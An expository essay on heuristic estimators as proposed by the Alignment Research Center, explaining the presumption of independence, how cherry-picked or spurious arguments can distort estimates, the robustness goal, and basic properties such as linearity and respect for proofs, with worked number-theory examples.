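# Exploitability and cherry-picking in heuristic estimators

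## What a heuristic estimator does, and what it means to exploit one

A heuristic estimator is a proposed algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it. The arguments need not amount to a proof, and a later argument may reverse a change that an earlier one made to the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), written at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. They wanted to estimate quantities such as the probability of a very rare failure in large computations, especially neural networks, where proofs are out of reach and random testing works badly. They listed the properties that such an algorithm should have, but knew of no algorithm that had them all.

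Because an estimator works only from the arguments it receives, whoever supplies them has some control over the answer. An estimator is exploitable if that person or program can move its output far from the truth in a direction they choose. Mathematicians have long reasoned in this revisable way without an algorithm, and their practice shows how well it can work and where it can be misused.

### The presumption of independence

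Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random integer up to a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and the same holds for the integer two above it. The probability that both are prime is extremely hard to calculate, but it can be estimated using the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until some argument shows how they are related. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N, and this number grows without limit as N increases. Applying the presumption again, this time across different pairs, gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, which is the twin prime conjecture.

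The guess is defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn it, and mathematicians have revised it. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. If divisibility of the two numbers by 3 were independent, the probability that 3 divides neither would be 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. But x has to avoid two of the three possible remainders when divided by 3, so the probability is 1/3, which is three quarters of 4/9. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and larger primes contribute factors closer and closer to 1. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, to 2C₂N/ln²N, where C₂ is roughly 0.660.

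If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is right, no further correction of this size remains. Counts of actual twin primes agree with the conjecture, but much less has been proved. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su announced that, with the help of an AI model, he had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous bound of 246. He told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture itself was still a long way from solved.

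We can apply the same reasoning to pairs (x, x + 1). Each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and no argument so far links the two, so the estimate is again N/ln²N and the probability of infinitely many prime pairs is again 1. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 form the only such pair. Including this simple observation changes the probability from 1 to 0.

The overlooked link can be much harder to see. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the same style of estimate predicts with probability 1 that a solution exists. A search of all values up to a million finds none, but that outcome had about a 5% chance under the estimate, so the search alone is weak evidence of a mistake. The prediction is overturned by an algebraic identity that builds a larger solution out of any given one, together with a proof that every large solution arises from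 smaller ones in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an unusual case and contrast it with Euler's 1769 conjecture that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. For that equation, the estimate predicted infinitely many solutions, thinly scattered, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

An estimated probability can drop from 1 to 0 because it accounts only for chance. For example, the rough formula predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but the interval holds four, the first being 10,007 and 10,009. Some of the excess is luck, and some comes from corrections that the rough formula leaves out. The estimated probabilities allow for the luck but not for a relation that nobody has yet pointed out, so a user cannot tell from a confident output how many relevant arguments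 are missing from the input.

### Estimators and proof verifiers

A proof verifier is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a purported proof and checks each step. It returns one of three outputs: the statement is true, the statement is false, or the submission is not a valid proof either way. In the last case it gives no verdict on the statement, however suggestive the submission may be. Once a sound verifier has accepted a proof, no later submission can undo the result, which doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. For example, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, developed with Anthropic's model Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Two Lean organisations certified it within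 a day, although the number theorist James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood it.

A heuristic estimator always gives an answer, but the answer lacks this finality. Its input is a formally specified quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and its output, G(Y | Π), is a single number, the best guess for Y given those arguments. With no arguments, it returns a default, G(Y | ∅). Π has to be a set because no single argument is conclusive. If Alice gives a reason to think Y is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator must combine the two. Y is a fixed number, not a random variable. The output resembles what a person would expect Y to be if they had done only the calculations in Π.

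Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a heuristic estimator incorporates the arguments in its input but does not search for others. A proof verifier does not search for proofs either, but this is harmless because without a proof it leaves the statement undecided. A heuristic estimator still gives an estimate when an argument is missing, and that estimate differs from the one it would give with the argument.

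The same paper supplies an example small enough to follow by hand. Take the square roots of the twenty integers from 101 to 120, write each in decimal form, and let Y be the sum of their sixth digits after the decimal point. Someone who has calculated nothing has no reason to favour any digit from 0 to 9, so each of the twenty gets the average value, 4.5, and

G(Y | ∅) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which one can give by checking that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. The estimate for that digit becomes 5, the other nineteen keep their default, and

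G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

A proof π₁₀₂ that the next digit is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78. An argument could also show only that a digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8, which would raise that digit's estimate from 4.5 to 6.5. The arguments researchers have in mind for neural networks would be far more complex than either kind.

### Bad luck, selection and spurious arguments

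The first step of that calculation made the estimate worse. The default of 90 was 12 too high, and the proof π₁₀₁, though correct, raised the error to 12.5. That digit was used because it comes first, and nobody chose it to mislead. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues argue that no estimator, however good, can avoid such steps. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either, so that the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both equal −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate further from it.

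This is bad luck, and it tends to average out. Given that A = 1, B and C have four equally likely combinations. The proof brings the estimate closer to the truth in three of them, and the mean squared error over all four falls from 3 to 2. Someone who gathers arguments without regard to their direction can expect each one to improve the estimate, even though some will make it worse.

That expectation no longer holds if someone cherry-picks the arguments, choosing them by whether they raise or lower the estimate. Every argument in a cherry-picked set can still be a valid proof. For example, someone could work out the digits in private and submit proofs of only the high ones. Christiano and colleagues expect anyone who searches for such misleading arguments to succeed in most cases. Checking the arguments one at a time will never reveal the fault, because it lies in what the set leaves out.

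A spurious argument is itself faulty, because it gives no good reason for the change it causes in the estimate, yet the estimator accepts it. Such an argument can consist entirely of true statements. Number theorists often use the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each integer x with probability 1/ln x. Suppose an estimator let anyone prove a property of the primes and then treated the primes as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues remark that this rule would make it trivial to reach any conclusion.

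For example, suppose a property holds for any set that either matches the primes up to one million or contains no twin pair between one million and two million. The primes have this property because they match themselves. A random set matches the primes up to one million with a probability below e^(−200,000), but it lacks twin pairs in the second million with a probability of about e^(−5,000). The second probability is tiny but far larger than the first, so almost every random set with the property has it because it lacks the twin pairs. The estimator would therefore report near certainty that there are no twin primes between one and two million, when in fact there are thousands.

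These problems need different remedies. A stricter rule for accepting arguments could block the trick with the Cramér model. No such rule helps against a one-sided choice of digits, because rejecting a correct calculation of the sixth digit of √101 would make the estimator worse. More arguments help against bad luck, but they help against selection only if they come from someone other than the person who made the selection.

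### Who chooses the arguments

G(Y | Π) depends only on Y and Π. If a neutral researcher and an adversary submit the same twelve digit proofs, they get the same estimate, although a sensible person who knew the source would trust the researcher's more. Christiano and colleagues accept this consequence. If someone chose an argument because it raised the estimate more than any other they could find, their failure to find a stronger one is evidence that a careful reasoner would take into account. An estimator cannot do this unless its input describes how the arguments were found. Christiano and colleagues still consider the output a reasonable belief as long as nobody cherry-picked the arguments, so the trustworthiness of an estimate depends partly on how its arguments were chosen.

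Neutrality is also harder to achieve than it sounds. The same paper informally surveys 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. Based on a random sample, it estimates that the researchers could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. It warns against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal estimator the researchers could neither reduce their own bias nor tell how often equally plausible arguments exist for false conclusions. A mathematician who believes a conjecture and looks for an argument in its favour is conducting a one-sided search, even with no wish to deceive anyone.

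A program that searches for arguments and keeps only those that raise the estimator's output, or only those that lower it, is biased by design. This bias doesn't require access to the true value or any intent to mislead. The program selects arguments only by their effect on the output, so it will collect true ones that push in the chosen direction, along with any spurious ones the estimator accepts that do the same.

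Some intended uses of heuristic estimators involve a search of this sort. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* describes a method for detecting when a neural network performs well on an input for an unusual reason. The first step is to find a set Π for which the estimated average loss (the network's average error on its training distribution) is low. Researchers can measure that loss directly, so they already know that a low estimate is correct and search only to find out why the loss is low. Another proposed use is to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to turn up in random samples. In that case, researchers have no measurement they can use to check whether a low estimate is due to the network or to the search.

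### The robustness goal

What protection could one ask for, then? It would be too much to demand that every set of valid arguments lead to a good estimate, since the digit example already rules that out. In the 2022 paper Christiano and colleagues ask for something weaker. They start from an informal heuristic argument that a quantity Y is about μ, for instance the argument above about twin primes, with Y the number of pairs below 2²⁵⁶. A good estimator should admit a formal version π of that argument, perhaps laborious to write out but straightforward, such that

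there exists π such that, for every set Π containing π, G(Y | Π) ≈ μ.

The order of the two quantifiers means that the defender picks π first. That single π must then keep the estimate close to μ, whatever arguments the adversary adds after reading it. If the order were reversed, the condition would guarantee only that every misleading set of arguments has some rebuttal. The adversary could answer that rebuttal with further arguments, the defender would need a new rebuttal, and the estimate might never settle.

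The guarantee covers only sets that contain π, so an adversary who controls the whole of Π can defeat it by leaving π out. Relying on the goal therefore requires that an honest party can put π in. In the digit example, the goal is easy to meet. If π consists of all twenty proofs, an estimator that respects proofs will return 78 whatever else anyone adds. The goal is harder to meet when a complete calculation is infeasible, as it is for twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, because π must then protect the estimate from misleading arguments without being a proof.

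The closeness required by "≈" depends on the problem. For twin primes, any correction beyond the known ones should become negligible as N grows. For the probability that SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, outputs all zeros, adjustments of around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but an argument for an adjustment of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

The goal is meant to exclude spurious arguments, but it doesn't define them, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no definition. Defining a spurious argument as one with a false step is too narrow, as the Cramér trick shows. Defining it as one that moves the estimate away from the truth is too broad, because that would rule out the correct proof about √101. Christiano and colleagues use a proxy instead. They consider only estimates that experts would be very surprised to see revised by much, and presume that any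 argument that does revise one of them is probably spurious.

The proxy is only as good as the experts' confidence. If somebody had put the pairs (x, x + 1) on the list before noticing that one of the two numbers is even, that fact would have counted as spurious, and an estimator would have scored well by ignoring it. Nobody would make that mistake with consecutive integers, but the identity for cubes is a more worrying precedent because finding it took real mathematical work. For twin primes the presumption seems safe enough, because number theorists have spent a long time looking for further corrections and the counts fit well.

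Passing on a fixed list of examples also proves little, because a programmer could write the expected answers into the estimator. The 2022 paper proposes either judging candidates on held-out examples, including a large private test set, or requiring the estimator to be simple. It also makes the goal conditional on a belief about cherry-picking. Selected arguments can keep changing the estimate of some infinite sums forever, but the paper suggests that only "poorly behaved" quantities of this kind are affected. It concedes that if a subtler form of selection worked on arbitrary quantities, the goal would be impossible and the project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

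## Testing an estimate by choosing which true facts it sees

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues work out how badly cherry-picking can distort an estimate. In their examples, the person doing the cherry-picking, whom we can call the selector, submits only correct calculations. The effects range from an estimate that is wrong until somebody supplies the missing facts to one that never settles, however many facts the estimator receives.

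### Why no estimator can rule out harmful arguments

The obvious safeguard would be a guarantee that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues call this property monotonic improvement. For every quantity Y, every set of arguments Π and every further argument π, it requires

|G(Y | Π ∪ {π}) − Y| ≤ |G(Y | Π) − Y|.

Proofs behave this way, but Christiano and colleagues left monotonic improvement off their list of desirable properties because they expect even an ideal estimator to violate it.

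The earlier example of A + B + C, whose estimate starts at 0, shows why. Each term is +1 or −1, so after a proof that A = 1 the sum must be 3, 1 or −1. The estimator's input is the same in all three cases, so it must return the same number, e. The error is no larger than before only if e is between 0 and 6 when the sum is 3, between 0 and 2 when it is 1, and between −2 and 0 when it is −1. Only e = 0 meets all three conditions, so the estimator could keep its guarantee only by ignoring the proof. But that would violate linearity, because the separate estimates for A, B and C are now 1, 0 and 0, and the estimate for the sum must equal their total. An estimator could avoid this problem by calculating B and C itself, but heuristic estimators are meant for quantities where nobody can do all the calculations.

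A selector who knows the three values can usually take advantage of this. Six of the eight possible combinations contain both signs, and in each of these, one term has the opposite sign to the sum. Showing a proof of that term alone moves the estimate from 0 to a value with the wrong sign and raises the error from 1 to 2. In the other two combinations, all three terms agree, so the selector has nothing misleading to show.

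### Selecting digits

The sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 allows a more damaging selection. In order, the digits are 5, 4, 1, 9, 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 8, 3, 5, 5, 8, 5, 9, 3, 0, 2 and 1. They add up to 78, and the default estimate is 90. Nine of them are above the default value of 4.5, and these nine add up to 60. If a selector proves only those nine, the other eleven keep their default and the estimate becomes

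60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5.

If the selector proves only the other eleven, which add up to 18, the estimate becomes

18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5.

Both sets of proofs are correct and concern the same twenty numbers, yet the two estimates are 51 apart. Both are also worse than the default estimate, which took no work and was off by 12. The high selection's estimate is off by 31.5 and the low selection's by 19.5.

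Most of the effect comes from a few proofs. Proving the two 9s and the two 8s raises the estimate to 106, and proving the other five high digits adds only 3.5 more. In the other direction, proving three of the four 0s lowers the estimate to 76.5, only 1.5 below the truth, and proving the remaining low digits lowers it further. A one-sided selection can therefore give a good answer by luck, and you can't tell from the output alone whether it has.

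The nine submitted digits contribute no error to the estimate. The eleven digits missing from the high selection total 31.5 less than their default values, which accounts for the entire error.

### How much one fact should change

A person shown nine digits, all of them 5 or more, might well become suspicious, since an impartial choice would produce such a run only about once in 512 tries. The estimator is given only the proofs, which provide no sound basis for the same suspicion. It could instead treat the nine digits as a sample of all twenty. Their average is about 6.7, which would put the sum at about 133, much further from the truth than 109.5.

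Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of revision. A deductive revision changes the estimated sum by the difference between a computed term's value and its previous estimate. An inductive revision also treats the term as evidence about uncomputed terms. Inductive revisions are usually much larger, and whether they are justified depends on how someone chose the examples. To be justified, a deductive revision requires only that the term belong to the sum. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in estimators that make only deductive revisions, and all of their cherry-picking examples assume such an estimator.

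*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, applies the deductive rule to a problem in number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the integer i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the integers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. An ordinary sampling estimate adds up λ at m points and divides by m. The post instead presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different points are unrelated, so it divides the same sum by 2³⁰. Mathematicians have proved that +1 and −1 are about equally common, but they have not proved that the values at different points are unrelated.

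Suppose a selector submits only a thousand points, all with λ equal to +1. Dividing their sum by m gives an average of 1, as though every integer had an even number of prime factors. Dividing by 2³⁰ gives about one millionth, which is harmless because the true average is close to 0. Under this deductive rule, the selector must submit more facts to move the estimate further, but the rule gives no protection against a selector who can submit enough of them. Submitting all the points where λ is +1, about half a billion of them, would raise the estimate to about 1/2. The post suggests evaluating λ at the first m integers or at m random ones, which avoids cherry-picking because neither choice depends on the values of λ.

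### The size of the error in a long sum

Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. If we treat the signs as independent, each term has a variance of 1, so the sum has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The true value is very probably within 300 of zero, so the default estimate of 0 is a good one. A selector who submits only the positive terms, about 5,000 of them, moves the estimate to about 5,000. The true sum is the number of positive terms minus the number of negative ones, so the error equals the number of negative terms withheld, which is also about 5,000, or fifty standard deviations.

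The general formula follows from comparing two ways of adding. Let |X| be the number of terms, let each have the same size c, and let ε be the standard deviation of their sum. Variances add, so ε² = |X|c², which gives c = ε/√|X|. If all the terms had the same sign, they would add up to

|X| × c = ε√|X|.

Christiano and colleagues say that cherry-picking can throw an estimate off by ε√|X|. When the terms are equal in size and have random signs, showing the estimator only the terms of one sign causes about half that error, because only about half the terms have that sign. With ε = 100 and |X| = 10,000, the formula gives 10,000, twice the 5,000 found above. For the same ε, the attack is weaker when the terms differ in size. If a few terms dominate the sum, cherry-picking can cause little more error than chance would.

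The square root appears because random signs mostly cancel. The size of the full sum typically grows in proportion to √|X|, while the sum of the positive terms alone grows in proportion to |X|. The error from selection is therefore larger, relative to the sum's ordinary uncertainty, when the sum has more terms. With a million terms, the same selection produces an error of about five hundred standard deviations.

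Correcting the bias takes nearly as much work as calculating the sum. Suppose an honest party computes a randomly chosen share of the 10,000 terms, and the selector then adds every positive term that is left. The error is the number of negative terms still missing. To reduce it to one standard deviation, which is 100 here, the honest party has to compute about 98% of the terms. For a million terms, the share rises to 99.8%. The robustness goal requires a single argument that protects the estimate against all later submissions, and for a sum like this, that argument would have to be close to a complete calculation.

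### Sums that never settle

A complete calculation does at least put an end to the selector's influence over a finite sum. For some infinite sums, nothing does. Christiano and colleagues consider

Y = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 without any visible pattern and s is a fixed number between 1/2 and 1. Later terms are smaller, and the exponent s controls how fast they shrink.

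If the signs behave like independent coin flips, Y is finite with probability 1. When we average Y² over the possible signs, the products of two different terms average to zero. This leaves the sum of 1/x²ˢ over all x, which is finite because 2s is greater than 1. This reasoning is about the problem from the outside, and nobody gives it to the estimator as an argument.

The positive terms alone add up to infinity, because on average they contribute half of the sum of 1/xˢ, which is infinite because s is less than 1. The negative terms likewise add up to minus infinity. Y is finite only because the two cancel, and a selector who withholds the negative terms prevents the cancellation. The selector can raise the estimate above any number by submitting enough positive terms, and the same person or a rival can then push it below any number by submitting enough negative ones. After any finite set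 of terms has been submitted, the remaining terms of each sign still have an infinite total, so whoever submits last decides the estimate, whatever arguments came before.

This effect is closely related to a result that Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century. He showed that if a series converges only through cancellation, reordering its terms can make it add up to any number. The selector controls the order in which the estimator receives the terms, and can delay some of them for as long as necessary.

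When s = 2, the sizes of the terms, 1/x², have a finite total of about 1.64, and the terms after the first thousand add up to less than 0.001. An honest party who submits the first thousand terms therefore fixes the estimate to within 0.001 of the truth, whatever anyone else adds. By contrast, when s is between 1/2 and 1, the terms after the first thousand have infinite total size, as do those after the first trillion. Christiano and colleagues use a variation on the same series to show that adding an opponent who argues for the other side does not restore convergence.

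### Why a provable bound does not help

One might blame the trouble on the lack of any provable limit to how large Y can be. Christiano and colleagues test this explanation with a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1. They take the same series with s = 2/3 and clip its running totals, replacing any total above 1 by 1 and any total below −1 by −1. The new Y is, roughly speaking, the value on which the clipped totals settle. (Formally it is their limit superior, which exists even if the totals never settle, and this is what makes the bound provable.)

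An estimator that respects proofs will keep its estimate between −1 and 1. Within those limits the selector still has complete control. Suppose the submitted terms add up to more than 100. For Y to be less than 1, the remaining terms would have to cancel more than 99 of that. If their signs are independent, their variance is at most

1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + … ≈ 3.6,

which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.9. A fall of 99 is about 52 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of so large a deviation is at most the variance divided by the square of the deviation, here 3.6/99², or about 0.04%. Christiano and colleagues put the chance that the running total of the remaining terms ever goes so far at less than 1%. Even at the full 1%, the estimate would be at least 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. By the same reasoning, submitted terms that add up to less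 than −100 bring the estimate down to −0.98 or lower.

But the selector has hidden this supposedly almost impossible cancellation. The negative terms it found and withheld add up to about −100. The estimator gives a nearly certain answer because it treats those terms as unexamined coin flips, although the selector has already examined them.

We can calculate how long the search takes. The first N weights 1/x^(2/3) add up to about 3N^(1/3) − 2.4, and about half of that belongs to the positive terms. Their total reaches 100 when

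1.5N^(1/3) − 1.2 ≈ 100,

so N^(1/3) is about 67.5 and N is about 307,000. The selector must search roughly 300,000 terms and submit about half of them. To swing the estimate from one end to the other, the submitted negative terms must then total −200, enough to outweigh the positive ones by 100. That means searching the first 2.4 million terms. The next swing requires about 8.1 million and the one after that about 19 million. The cost grows roughly with the cube of the number of swings, but it's always finite, so the estimate can go back and forth for ever regardless of the true value of Y.

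The threshold of 100 makes the proof simple, but an attacker needs less. If the submitted terms add up to only 10, the remaining terms must still cancel 9 of that, which is nearly five standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, which is much sharper than Chebyshev's for sums of random signs, puts the chance of this below 1 in 70,000. Searching about 400 terms is usually enough to reach 10. The number of terms needed also depends on the exponent. Reaching 100 takes about 59,000 terms when s = 0.6 but about 16 trillion when s = 0.9, because the positive terms then add up so slowly. Even if an estimate never converges in theory, it may be impossible for any real selector to move it very far.

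Still, the bound helps very little. It limits the error to the width of the interval, but the selector can cause an error that large. Every probability has such a bound, since it lies between 0 and 1, and that alone gives no protection against selected arguments.

### Which quantities are affected

The conjecture that only "poorly behaved" quantities are affected is hard to make precise. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a condition similar to absolute integrability might guarantee that an estimate settles. For a series, the corresponding condition is that the absolute values of the terms have a finite sum, as they do when s = 2. But a heuristic estimator has to handle arbitrary mathematical expressions, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to define the condition for those. They also find it disappointing that a provable bound is not enough to ensure it.

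Christiano and colleagues' examples of estimates that never settle give the conjecture some support. Each needs infinitely many terms whose sizes add up to infinity, and few quantities of practical interest are like that. But the 10,000-term sum is finite, and the sizes of its terms add up to only 10,000, yet its estimate goes wrong by fifty standard deviations and recovers only after the estimator has seen nearly all the terms. They call this a serious failure for finite sums. The robustness goal requires an estimate to settle quickly, while a finite total size guarantees only that it settles eventually. So either "poorly behaved" has to include some quite ordinary finite sums, or the goal has to assume a limit on what the selector can compute.

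A limit of that kind does protect very large sums. Each submitted term of a ±1 sum moves the estimate by 1, so moving it by one standard deviation takes √|X| terms. That is 100 terms for a sum of 10,000 terms, but 2¹²⁸ for a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, which no computer could produce. The estimated number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶ is safe for a similar reason. It is about 5 × 10⁷², and a selector who submitted a trillion actual twin prime pairs would raise it by less than a trillion. A sum is exposed when a selector can compute √|X| of its terms but nobody can compute them all. If the selector can submit a trillion terms, this range extends to sums of about 10²⁴ terms.

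How reassuring this is depends on an assumption behind all the examples, that the only way to change the estimate of a term is to compute that term. An argument about structure can change the estimates of many terms at once. For example, one of any two consecutive integers is even, which rules out infinitely many candidate prime pairs. If a selector could find a large supply of such arguments, all valid and all moving the estimate in the same direction, it would no longer need one fact for each unit of movement. The robustness goal depends on no such supply existing. Nobody has shown that one exists for ordinary quantities, but the examples in the appendix can't settle the question because they consist of single computed terms.

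In the 2024 paper on iterated expectations, Christiano and colleagues return to cherry-picking as an open challenge but do not test the earlier conjecture. They allow that the selector may have limited computing power, and they ask what G(Y | π) should be when π computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. One option is to return the total of the positive terms and use a separate measure of quality to mark π as a poor argument. The other is to require the estimator itself to detect the selection. They leave the choice open. The 2026 post still describes an adversarially robust estimator as something ARC plans to build.

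## Checking the basic properties one by one

The selector in the digit example submitted only correct and relevant calculations. An estimator can resist many cruder attacks by meeting some basic requirements. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues list six, without claiming that these are enough to make an estimator reasonable. Four have exact formulas. The other two, about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence, are stated only informally, and they aren't formalised in the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues either. The easiest way to see what each requirement contributes is to remove it and look at what an attacker can then do.

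### Rewording the question

An estimator should return the right value for a constant. For every number c and every set of arguments Π,

G(c | Π) = c.

A well-meant adjustment can violate this property, even though it looks too obvious to need stating. Suppose a cautious programmer scales every estimate down by 10%, so that the default for the digit sum Y falls from 90 to 81. Someone can then manipulate the estimate without supplying any arguments. To get a lower figure, they ask for Y + 1,000 and subtract 1,000 from the answer. The estimator returns 0.9 × 1,090 = 981, which leaves −19, although a sum of digits cannot be negative. To get a higher figure, they ask for Y − 1,000 and add 1,000 back, which gives 0.9 × (−910) + 1,000 = 181, although twenty digits can add up to at most 180.

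The formula applies only to a number written as a numeral. Christiano and colleagues point out that it makes the estimate of 2 equal 2 but does not by itself make the estimate of 2 × 2 equal 4. An attacker can therefore still disguise a constant by writing it as a calculation.

Linearity deals with questions that someone has split into parts. For constants a and b and any quantities X and Y,

G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

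Christiano and colleagues show what happens without it by describing a deliberately bad estimator. The only arguments it accepts are proofs that a quantity lies between two bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A reasonable guess for the product AB is 1/4. The midpoint estimator returns 1/2, because the only provable bounds on AB are 0 and 1. It returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) for the same reason. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

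Suppose AB = 1 means that a system fails. Estimating AB directly gives a failure probability of 1/2. But AB also equals A − A(1 − B), and estimating those two terms separately gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Adding up the estimates for the three safe cases and subtracting the total from 1 gives −1/2. Whoever decides how to split the question can therefore choose among these answers. With ten such conditions there are 1,024 cases, and their estimates add up to 512 instead of 1.

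The midpoint estimator always stays within the proved bounds, and its answer doesn't change if someone repeats or reorders the proofs, but these properties don't help against this attack. Linearity helps because it makes every way of splitting the question give the same total. However, it doesn't ensure that the estimates of the parts are correct. Estimates of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for the four products would satisfy linearity as well as four estimates of 1/4.

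### Overriding a proof

Respect for proofs says that if someone can prove Y ≥ 0, there is a corresponding heuristic argument π* such that

G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π containing π*.

To see what can go wrong without it, take ten numbers, each +1 or −1, and let Y be the square of their sum. Then Y equals 10 plus twice the sum of the products of all 45 pairs. Without information about a pair, the estimator takes its product to be 0, so its default estimate for Y is 10. Suppose five of the numbers are +1 and five are −1, so the true value of Y is 0. Then 25 pairs have opposite signs and a product of −1. A selector who submits only those 25 products brings the estimate down to 10 − 50 = −40, even though a square cannot be negative.

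If the estimator respected proofs, a one-line proof that squares are never negative would keep its estimate for a square at 0 or above, but only once someone submitted the proof. Cumulant propagation, a method that Christiano and colleagues propose and then judge inadequate, has the other five properties but can return a negative estimate for a square.

Combined with linearity, respect for proofs also covers equalities. If X and Y are provably equal, then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least zero. Submitting both proofs forces the two estimates to agree, whatever other arguments are added. In the disguised constant example, a proof that 2 × 2 = 4 fixes the estimate at 4. The amount of protection depends on the proof system, and Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to respect as many proofs as possible. Even then, the estimate can still be manipulated within a proved bound, as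 in the clipped series example.

### Repetition and padding

Repeating an argument, or changing the order of the arguments, should make no difference. If the lists π₁, …, πₙ and π′₁, …, π′ₘ contain the same arguments once we ignore repeats and order, then

G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ) = G(Y | π′₁, …, π′ₘ).

The notation G(Y | Π) builds this in, because a set has neither duplicates nor an order. A real program, however, reads its input one item at a time, and a programmer can easily get this wrong. Suppose the program adds a correction whenever it receives a digit proof. The sixth digit of √104 is 9, which is 4.5 above the default, so the first submission correctly raises the digit sum from 90 to 94.5. After thirty submissions of the same proof, the estimate is

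90 + 30 × 4.5 = 225,

well above the maximum of 180. Thirty copies of the proof that the sixth digit of √105 is 0 would instead bring the estimate down to −45.

The order of arguments matters when a program gives too much weight to the latest one. Suppose a program moves its estimate halfway towards the value each new argument supports. If the estimate starts at 90, an argument for 100 followed by an argument for 60 leaves it at 77.5. The opposite order leaves it at 87.5, so a person arguing for either value would want to speak last.

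An attacker can get around the removal of exact copies by rewording an argument. One proof about √104 might show that it lies between 10.198039 and 10.198040, and another that it lies between 10.1980390 and 10.1980391. These are different proofs of the same fact, and an attacker could write thirty of them. Respect for proofs and linearity help here because together they fix the digit's estimate at 9, however many of these proofs the estimator receives.

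Inconclusive arguments don't have this protection. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report on a statistical model that combines many indicators, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The report adds a harder case, in which two different newspapers base their stories on the same wire service report. The second newspaper provides some extra evidence, but less than an independent report would. A rule against repetition excludes the second copy of the same newspaper but does not account for the source that the two different newspapers share.

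Christiano and colleagues run into the same difficulty when estimating the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a network. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. One argument improves on a crude estimate by using the average weight of the links that leave each point, and another by using the average weight of those that arrive. To combine the two arguments, they imagine drawing links at random, with heavier links more likely, and presume that having exactly one link leave each point is independent of having exactly one arrive at each point.

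The combined estimate does better than either argument alone on many networks. On some networks with very uneven weights, though, it does much worse than the crude estimate, which uses neither argument. Drawing the same link twice makes both conditions fail, so the combined estimate counts one cause twice. No argument was repeated and no claim was false, so someone had to notice that the two arguments overlapped. The paper repairs this by presuming independence only among draws that contain no repeated link.

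Irrelevant arguments should have no effect either. Informally, if π* is irrelevant to Y, then

G(Y | Π ∪ {π*}) = G(Y | Π).

Suppose an estimator fills in each unknown digit with the average of the digits it has seen so far, wherever they came from. An attacker proves that the sixth digit of √6 is 9. √6 is not one of the twenty square roots, but the estimate for the digit sum jumps from 90 to 180. If the attacker instead proves that the sixth digit of √3 is 0, the estimate drops to 0.

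The second example also shows why the property is hard to formalise. √3 is not one of the twenty square roots, but 108 = 36 × 3, so √108 is six times √3. Anyone who knows the first eight decimals of √3 can work out that the sixth digit of √108 is 4. A calculation about √3 is therefore relevant to the digit sum once someone supplies this identity. Judging relevance by subject matter would exclude a useful argument, and calling an argument irrelevant whenever it failed to change the estimate would be circular.

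### Assumed and hidden relations

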